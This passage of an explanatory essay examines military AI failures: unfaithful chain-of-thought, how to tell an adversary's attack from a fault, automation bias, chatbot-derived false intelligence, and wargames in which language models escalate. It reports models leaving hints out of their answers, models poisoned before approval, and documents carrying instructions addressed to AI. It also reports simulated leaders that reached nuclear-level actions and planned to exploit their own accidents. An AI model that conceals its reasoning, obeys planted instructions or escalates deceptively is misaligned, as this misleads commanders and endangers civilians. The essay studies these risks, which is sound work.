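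A model's final answer is a poorer record of how it reached that answer than its written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 switched answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer left it out. The reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent. A force that stores only the answers loses useful evidence. Asking the chatbot later why it gave an answer doesn't recover that evidence, because it writes a new, plausible explanation without access to the earlier calculation.

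*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation false, because any short account of a huge calculation must omit something. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, so the written reasoning had mattered in those cases.

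They also generated many replies to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 replies. Two other models stayed below 50 per cent, and the extra replies hardly helped when the hint was placed in data tags. The objection is sound about what "unfaithful" means, but it is less useful to an investigator. A staff officer usually reads one reply, and if every reply had the same chance of mentioning the hint, 90 per cent over 16 replies would mean only about 13 per cent for each.

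### Attack or fault?

An enemy's attack and an ordinary fault can produce the same false label. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, lists enemy hacking alongside bias, a manufacturer's fault and corrupted software as reasons a system may not work as designed.

The right response depends on whether the failure was a fault or an attack. If the detector mistook the bus because it had seen few buses from above, engineers can add such pictures to its training data, and commanders can stop using it in towns in the meantime. If an enemy disguised the bus to provoke a strike, commanders should expect him to do it again, warn every unit that uses the same model, and recheck other detections from the area. They may also want to hide that they have noticed. If commanders mistake an attack for a fault, the enemy can repeat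 it with a new disguise, while the opposite error sends analysts after someone who did nothing and leaves the fault in the model uncorrected.

| Evidence | Points to an attack | Points to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The object, seen close up | A pattern or part with no ordinary purpose | An ordinary object in unusual light or surroundings |
| The camera's file and the file the model received | Someone altered the picture in between | The files match |
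| The model's weights | They differ from the approved version and no one logged an update | They match |
| Documents a chatbot read | One contains an instruction addressed to AI | None does, and repeated runs give varying answers |
| Raw radio signals behind a ship's position | They came from somewhere other than the ship | They came from the ship, whose equipment was faulty |
| Earlier tests in similar conditions | The error was rare and now recurs | The error was common |

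None of these signs is conclusive. The weights will match the approved version even if an adversary poisoned the model before the force approved it, and a mismatch may be the result of a technician altering a file by accident.

Investigators may be tempted to reason from who benefited, but this is weak evidence. Suppose attacks cause 5 per cent of serious errors, and the enemy benefits from 90 per cent of attacks and from 30 per cent of ordinary faults. If he benefited from this error, the chance that he caused it is:

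(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14 per cent

Suppose investigators find a calculated pattern on the bus, which they would find in half of attacks but only 0.5 per cent of faults. On that evidence alone, the chance of an attack is 84 per cent. They should therefore look quickly for things that seldom occur by accident, before someone tows the bus away.

Spoofing sometimes leaves no pattern, altered file or planted text to find. The officer in the earlier example only sent fuel trucks one at a time along paved roads. Only evidence of his intention, such as a captured order, would show that he caused the detector's misses.

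### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a failure can be hard to explain even when people wrote all the system's rules. The American Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar and classifies them by written criteria, such as speed and flight path. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

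The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several contributing causes. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, gave no reply and had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

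We can't single out one of these as the cause of the deaths, just as we couldn't single out the roof or the tube as the cause of the output in the earlier example. A narrower criterion, a working transponder or a data link might each have saved the aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war in a 2005 report and also found problems with identifying friendly aircraft and sharing the air picture. It criticised the largely automatic way Patriot was operated, which suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

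The F/A-18 case also shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a fault. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from interference between Patriot radars. An enemy transmitter could also create one, and the operators had no easy way to tell the difference.

Investigators of the Tornado's loss could read the classification criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. If the classifier had been a neural network, they would have had to run it on thousands of simulated flight paths to estimate what it would classify as a missile, and they could still have missed the path that mattered.

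### Does lawful command require explanations?

The law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Boothby asks whether a force can comply if it relies on a process whose results nobody can explain. He worries most that a system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, then apply the same logic with disastrous results. The skin-lesion model that relied on doctors' ink marks had this fault.

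The campaign group Article 36 wants the law to require "explicability" in autonomous weapons. This would prohibit some kinds of systems and make it easier to hold people to account for using the others. Boothby doesn't go as far, but he expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and demand more of it where errors would be more serious. He accepts that people make mistakes too, but notes that investigators can usually identify a human error and learn from it.

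Wood argues that explanations are worth much less in combat than their supporters think. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and a soldier can use them responsibly if he knows when they work. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission, and a list made beforehand of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use. When a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read.

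He also fears that explanations could do harm. Commanders might treat them as a formality and assume that anyone who can read them can run the system. He would prefer handlers who train with one system and learn how it behaves, as a dog handler does with a dog. As an example of a problem that explanations can't fix, he cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between people and machines, not a lack of understanding of the ship's combat system.

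Part of this disagreement is about what "understand" means. When Article 36 calls for a ban on systems that operators can't effectively understand, it means that operators must understand what the weapon will and won't hit, which doesn't require them to be programmers. Wood would call most of this understanding predictability, and he wants it too.

His case is strong for an operator with seconds to decide, but the comparison with a dog has limits. A handler works with one animal for years, while many people share Maven, and an update can change how a model behaves. Familiarity comes from seeing past behaviour, so it helps least when an enemy presents something new. An operator also can't tell from familiarity that a system has been right for the wrong reasons.

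Wood thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design systems and find their faults, so his scepticism doesn't extend to what happens after a failure. A force that accepted his whole argument would still need to keep the inputs, versions and logs. It would also need these records to answer the families of the people on the bus, because a handler's feel for the machine would be of no use to them.

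## What happens when commanders rely on a deceived or faulty system?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders received an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

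### From a query to a boarding party

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The Indian Express says instead that the analyst chose the mixture of sources and fed it to the chatbot, in which case the analyst had at least seen the sources.

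| Step | What could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest | The analyst missed the error |
| AI turns the findings into a report | A label saying that a chatbot had reached the conclusion | Officials discovered AI's part only later |
| The report circulates | A second analyst reviews the evidence | Nothing public shows whether anyone did |
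| Commanders plan the boarding | They ask for the underlying intelligence | They began preparing on the strength of the report |
| The operation is about to start | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

Checking the evidence behind the report exposed the mistake. Rereading the report itself would probably not have helped. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that it looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the closer look, so it is unclear whether a rule requires one before any boarding, which would be a sound but late safeguard, or whether the military was lucky that one officer had doubts.

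The standard format may have done as much harm as the chatbot's mistake. A chatbot's answer already doesn't show the probabilities behind it, as Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer with special operations units, illustrates in *The Dangers of Overreliance on Generative AI in the CT Fight* (2025). The second use of AI then removed any roughness in the analyst's notes that might have made a reader cautious.

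CNN's account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Four people described the planned interception. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" also come from sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The ship's name and the date are not public either, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

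The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and no later official statement appears to confirm or deny the story. Three senators demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In late October two members of the House of Representatives cited the incident in a letter to President Trump and asked for a briefing by 11 November (FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). These letters add political weight to the story but no evidence, because they rely on press reports.

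The chatbot seems to have fabricated or misread something, as language models do, and no source blames an adversary. One of CNN's sources said it was not the only such error in the intelligence community, but the public has no figures. Cases like this also give a poor idea of how often errors happen, because they come to light only when someone catches the error, and a false report that nobody checks stays in the files as intelligence.

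### How much should a commander believe an alert?

Commanders usually hear how often a system detects real targets and how often it raises a false alarm. What they need to know is how likely a given alert is to be right, and this also depends on how common real targets are. Bayes' rule combines the three:

*P*(target | alert) = *d* × *b* ÷ [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

Here *b* is the share of sites that hold a real target, *d* is the share of real targets the system detects, and *f* is the share of sites without a real target where it raises a false alarm. Suppose a force searches 10,000 sites, and 1 in 100 holds a missile launcher. The system detects 95 per cent of launchers and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of empty sites. The enemy then puts convincing decoys at 10 per cent of the empty sites, and the system reports them as often as it reports real launchers.

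| | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts at real launchers | 95 | 95 |
| Alerts at decoys | 0 | 941 |
| Alerts at empty sites | 99 | 89 |
| Total alerts | 194 | 1,125 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 49% | 8% |

Even without enemy interference, an alert from this apparently excellent system is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, because empty sites outnumber launchers 99 to 1. With the decoys, only about one alert in twelve is correct. The software hasn't changed, so engineers who repeated their original test would still get 95 and 1 per cent.

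The total number of alerts rises almost sixfold, and an attentive staff might notice. But they would also expect a surge of alerts when a war begins and the enemy moves its launchers out of storage. The enemy can also use fewer decoys. With decoys at only 1 per cent of empty sites, the total rises by about half, to 287, and 33 per cent of alerts are right.

The same arithmetic applies to intelligence reports. Suppose one cargo ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot that reads manifests always spots them but wrongly reports them on one innocent ship in 1,000. Only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be right. The rarer the thing a system reports, the more evidence a commander should ask for before acting. This is hard because rare discoveries are often the most urgent.

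### Experiments on automation bias

The calculation leaves out the person who reads the alert. If that person catches most false alarms, the force can tolerate many of them. Experiments suggest that people catch fewer than they should because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In an influential early experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had none. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the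 gauges contradicted it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, to identify aircraft. Participants gave a first answer, and most then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as highly competent or less so. They measured how often people changed their answers.

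People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder pictures, greater general trust in AI and a description of the adviser as competent also affected how people responded. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the pattern may not hold for soldiers. If it does, the rapid spread of GenAI.mil may have moved many people from no experience to a little, where overreliance was greatest.

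*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments that made the stakes feel more real. In them, 558 people played a drone operator. They saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. They reversed themselves in more than half of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for first answers to about 50 per cent for final ones. The participants were students and online volunteers, and the task was so hard that some deference was reasonable.

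Chatbots also persuade through conversation. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A chatbot could easily reinforce an analyst's existing suspicion of a ship in the same way.

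Few published experiments measure how serving officers respond to wrong advice from AI. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their attitudes to AI, and described the work in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023. Their trust depended on how a system would be used and how humans would oversee it. This is encouraging, but a questionnaire gives officers time to reflect, and their answers may not predict how they would respond to an alert at three in the morning. Training could make soldiers better than students at resisting bad advice. It can also make them more likely to follow it, as with the Patriot crew who had learned to trust their system before they shot down a British Tornado.

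### Why human approval can become a formality

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by promising that a human will approve every strike. How much this helps depends on what the human can tell apart. Each approval changes the odds that an alert is right in this way:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of right alerts approved ÷ share of wrong alerts approved)

In the example without decoys, there are 95 correct alerts for every 99 wrong ones, so 49 per cent are correct. If a careful analyst approves 90 per cent of the correct alerts and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, 81 per cent of the approved alerts are correct. A hurried analyst who approves 99 per cent of the correct alerts and 95 per cent of the wrong ones raises the share only to 50 per cent, and so contributes almost nothing despite being "in the loop" for every alert.

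Decoys make the work harder for the careful analyst too. If half of them fool him as well, only about 15 per cent of the alerts he approves are right. At ten minutes an alert, checking takes about 32 hours without decoys and 188 with them, so he will be under pressure to spend less time on each.

On the first day of the war on Iran, American forces struck a target about every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on an approval, because many officers shared the work and staff could have prepared some of the targets long before. But if a thorough check took two hours, checking the day's thousand or so targets would take about 2,000 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 167 people.

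In *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Yuval Abraham reported a much more direct account of hurried approval. Lavender was an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One unnamed intelligence officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although the army's own check had reportedly found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Even a diligent officer could learn little in 20 seconds beyond what was on the screen. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

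Even with more time, an officer might not check a system's output. If the system has been right the last 200 times, he has learned to see checking as wasted effort. He may also have to justify refusing a strike but not approving one, and if he wrongly refuses a strike on an enemy launcher, the launcher survives to fire. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and one source said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The officials also said that younger analysts may be more willing to trust AI.

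Written rules could help, but the Pentagon seems to have few. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a source familiar with military policy told CNN there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. A useful rule would specify what the human must review. For the Chinese ship, a requirement to read the manifest before signing might have been enough.

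### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed 123 children, according to a Pentagon inquiry that officials described to Bloomberg (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all. Much of what went wrong had nothing to do with AI, although the strike has become the leading example of an AI-assisted disaster.

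The underlying data were out of date. The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database. Other staff reviewed the building in later years without updating the entry.

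Maven combined this information with much else and presented it to planners. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. It didn't, and nobody has shown that it was designed to. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike the company built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target, so at least some of this checking was technically possible. The staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the intelligence, much like the students who ignored their gauges because the computer aid hadn't alerted them.

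Human decisions also made the error harder to catch. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

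How much AI contributed is still in dispute. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans, but it appeared in March, long before the accounts of overreliance on Maven. The strongest opposing claim is that Maven recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes that claim to Bloomberg. Retired general David Petraeus accepts that AI helped with targeting but believes a person made the final decision. He has no stated role in the inquiry, which was still unpublished on 23 October.

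These claims are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because a human-made database listed it as a military base, and an officer could then have approved it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. Few serious critics need to claim that it did, because their concern is that software helped a false entry pass quickly through a process in which people had stopped looking for them.

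Chatbots may also have played a part in the campaign. Two sources said that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, but the Pentagon has not said exactly how. Nothing public connects Claude to the choice of the school.

The school would probably have survived if its database entry had been correct, whatever software the planners used. Without Maven, planners could have taken the same address from the same database and made the same mistake. The case against AI is therefore mostly about pace. If the software allowed a command to attack a thousand sites in a day when its staff could properly check only a few hundred, it helped cause the strike even though it worked as designed. But a command could also have used the same software at a slower pace and spent the time saved on checking.

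The strike was a malfunction of the whole targeting process. Whether Maven also malfunctioned depends on what its users were told to expect in the contract and training. Investigators could settle much of this with Maven's logs, which should show whether the software ranked the site or merely displayed an old entry, what the approving officer saw, and how long he looked.

### Commanders make such mistakes without AI

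Supporters of military AI reply that people deceived and confused one another in war long before militaries used AI. In 1944 dummy tanks and false radio traffic helped persuade German commanders that the main Allied landing would come at Calais, and they kept divisions there for weeks after the invasion of Normandy. If AI makes fewer mistakes than tired officers do, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

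The USS Vincennes is an often-cited case. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles at it, killing everyone on board.

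The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The airliner had been climbing the whole time and sending a civilian identification code. An operator picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport, and the label "F-14" spread through the control room. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to distort what they saw without realising it.

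The people erred even though the sensors were right, which supports the case made by the system's supporters. A program that compared successive altitudes and announced "climbing" might have saved the airliner. But the captain already had the most advanced combat system of its day. Its large displays didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it from changing numbers on a small screen. Wood's diagnosis of poor teamwork between people and machines therefore fits the accident better than human error alone does. As in the recent cases, a wrong label came early, and most of those who saw it afterwards treated it as fact.

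*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts Aegis with Patriot. It argues that the Navy's and Army's different approaches to training and doctrine affected how much crews deferred to similar machines. The Army had leaned towards automatic operation, while the Navy left more to human judgement, which has its own dangers, as the Vincennes showed.

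A fair comparison would have to test people alone, the system alone, and people using the system. Matched teams of officers could spend the same amount of time judging the same past cases, for which investigators had since established the truth. The cases would need realistic proportions of real targets, as well as decoys and planted documents from a red team that had studied both the software and the officers. The Pentagon's accuracy figures cover Maven and human analysts separately, but not analysts using Maven.

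Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding AI tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, people tended to override it in the wrong cases. Few of these experiments resemble war, but they are a good reason not to assume that a careful officer working with a good model will do better than either alone.

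Such a trial would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong strikes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,300 cases for each method. They could use fewer if they concentrated on hard cases, but the results would apply less well to ordinary operations.

Error rates alone could still mislead, because AI also changes how many strikes a force carries out. Suppose a staff working without AI approves 100 strikes a day and gets 4 per cent wrong, or four strikes. With AI, it approves 300 a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, or six strikes. The error rate has halved, but 50 per cent more people may die by mistake each day. If the faster campaign ends the war in half the time, however, the total number of wrong strikes will be lower than it would have been without AI. A fair comparison would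 need to count wrong strikes over the whole campaign, as well as the real threats that each method missed. Investigators would also need to visit enough of the sites afterwards to find mistakes that nobody reported.

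## Could such an error start or widen a war?

A wrong strike can lead to many more deaths than it causes directly if the country it hits strikes back. There is no public evidence that an AI error has started or widened a war, although the chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a ship from China, a nuclear power. The argument that an AI error could do so rests mainly on how past crises and false alarms developed, and on simulations.

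### How a false report could spread

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, both patrol a strait. A's software labels a group of B's fishing boats as missile boats moving into firing positions. A's officers think they have ten minutes to respond, too little time to send an aircraft to look, so they put their own missile batteries on alert. B's commanders, who don't know about the mistaken label, see A preparing to fire for no apparent reason and order their warships out of port. A's software detects the warships and raises its estimate of the threat. This seems to confirm the first report, even though the warships sailed only because of it.

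A war requires every step to go wrong. Suppose A's software makes 100 serious false reports a year, and A's staff fail to catch 5 per cent of them in time. B answers 20 per cent of the resulting alerts with one of its own, and 2 per cent of those exchanges end in shooting. The expected number of clashes is:

100 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year

That is one clash in 50 years. If a crisis doubles each of the three percentages, because staff are hurried and both sides expect an attack, the rate rises eightfold, to about one clash every six years. These numbers are invented to illustrate how moderate increases at several steps can multiply into a large one.

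Whether the exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. If every response is 0.7 times as strong as the one before, the tenth is only 3 per cent as strong as the original action, but at 1.3 times it is about 14 times as strong. Faster software does not necessarily make the responses stronger, but it leaves less time to stop them. Ten responses at one a day give leaders more than a week to telephone each other, while ten responses five minutes apart take less than an hour.

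### The comparison with stock-market crashes

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks compares this danger to "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse. He asks whether military AI could produce similar feedback loops.

The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. According to the American regulators' joint report, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster still. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

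The fund's program treated rising volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when its own selling had helped to raise the volume. A's software made the same mistake about B's warships, so the comparison holds in that important respect. The crash also fits the pattern described earlier, in which parts that each work as designed fail in combination.

A deliberate deception can also feed such a loop. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to "spoofing", which in finance means placing orders one intends to cancel. Prosecutors said his false orders contributed to the 2010 crash, though economists disagree about how much.

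In the flash crash, the exchange could halt trading for everyone, and officials later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Nobody can pause two armies at once or cancel a missile strike. However, the trading programs acted without human approval, whereas a person still approves most military attacks. A military escalation would therefore probably develop more slowly than a flash crash, but would be harder to undo.

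Danks recommends keeping people involved because the tricks that fool image software seldom fool people. He thinks they offer less protection in intelligence work, where AI sifts more data than they can read. Some sensors also run AI and pass on only what it flags, so the original picture may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. Leaders who make every decision themselves could therefore still respond to an attack that isn't happening.

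### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. The US General Accounting Office reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981) that data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system by mistake.

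An AI adviser that saw only those screens would probably have made things worse. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) points out that engineers would have to train such a system largely on simulations, because no nuclear exchange has ever happened. A model trained that way could easily have mistaken a simulated attack for a real one, with high confidence. An adviser that compared the screens with the raw sensor data could have reported the contradiction in seconds, but so could an ordinary program without machine learning.

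The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, described in David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), was harder to expose. Less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, but missiles would not yet have come within its range. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

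Petrov therefore had much less evidence than the Americans had in 1979. Radar later showed no missiles, which confirmed his judgement, but he had to report before then. An AI model trained on many such reflections might have recognised this one, but the satellite system was new, and engineers might not have had examples with the same combination of sun, cloud and viewing angle. A chatbot might have repeated Petrov's argument about the five missiles, but these models are inconsistent, and it might have given different advice when asked again. A confident AI warning could also have led a less sceptical officer to ignore his doubts. The Soviet computer had already rated its warning as highly reliable.

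The rarity of real attacks matters too, as it did for the launcher alerts. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10 million before the alarm, it is about 1 in 10,000 afterwards, and an officer can safely assume a fault. But if a crisis has already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50 per cent.

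Both precedents can support either side of the argument. People stopped both errors, which favours human control. But they did so by using another source of information or by distrusting the machine, and automation bias weakens that distrust. Geist and Lohn also think AI could help, since more reliable early warning would reduce the danger of retaliating against an attack that never happened.

### Language models in simulated crises

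Researchers have also given language models control of fictional countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training, running each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in total.

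All five models escalated early and built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks were between 0.13 and 0.21 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent of those of the GPT-4 version without safety training. The researchers scored escalation by giving −2 points for a calming action and 60 for a nuclear one. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 between the first and last days. Most of the other rises were too small to rule out chance. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and these models are now several generations old.

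Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

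| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or a higher one. A nuclear weapon did not necessarily go off in all of these games, because some of the higher-level actions were only threats. Claude, for example, described a strategic nuclear threat as staying below actual nuclear use.

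The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the computer had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had acted learned that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". After a nuclear-level action, intended or not, the opponent moved down the scale only 25 per cent of the time. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

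GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest actions rose from nuclear posturing to the level of strategic nuclear threats. The games with deadlines also used different crisis stories, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will be cautious in a crisis because it seems cautious in an unhurried test.

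The rules explain some of the aggression. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions for some models also included a statement that their opportunity might not come again. A model trying to win had a strong reason to avoid the eight available concessions, and no model chose any of them, though Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which used separate questions, produced far less nuclear use than this long contest.

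More fundamentally, simulations like these don't show what real staffs would do. The models played leaders, but in practice a model would more likely advise people who can telephone the other side, ask for more intelligence or ignore the advice. The models also faced no real losses. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He is concerned about their growing role in advice and analysis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all his games were in English and asks whether models might show more restraint in another language.

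Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. This comparison helps a little, but it doesn't show how staffs with an AI adviser would differ from staffs without one. Researchers could test that by running the same crisis with both kinds of staff and giving some of them deliberately wrong advice. Until they do, the simulations are better evidence that a model's restraint depends on its circumstances than that AI would make a war more likely.

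### Does a system that can be deceived weaken deterrence?

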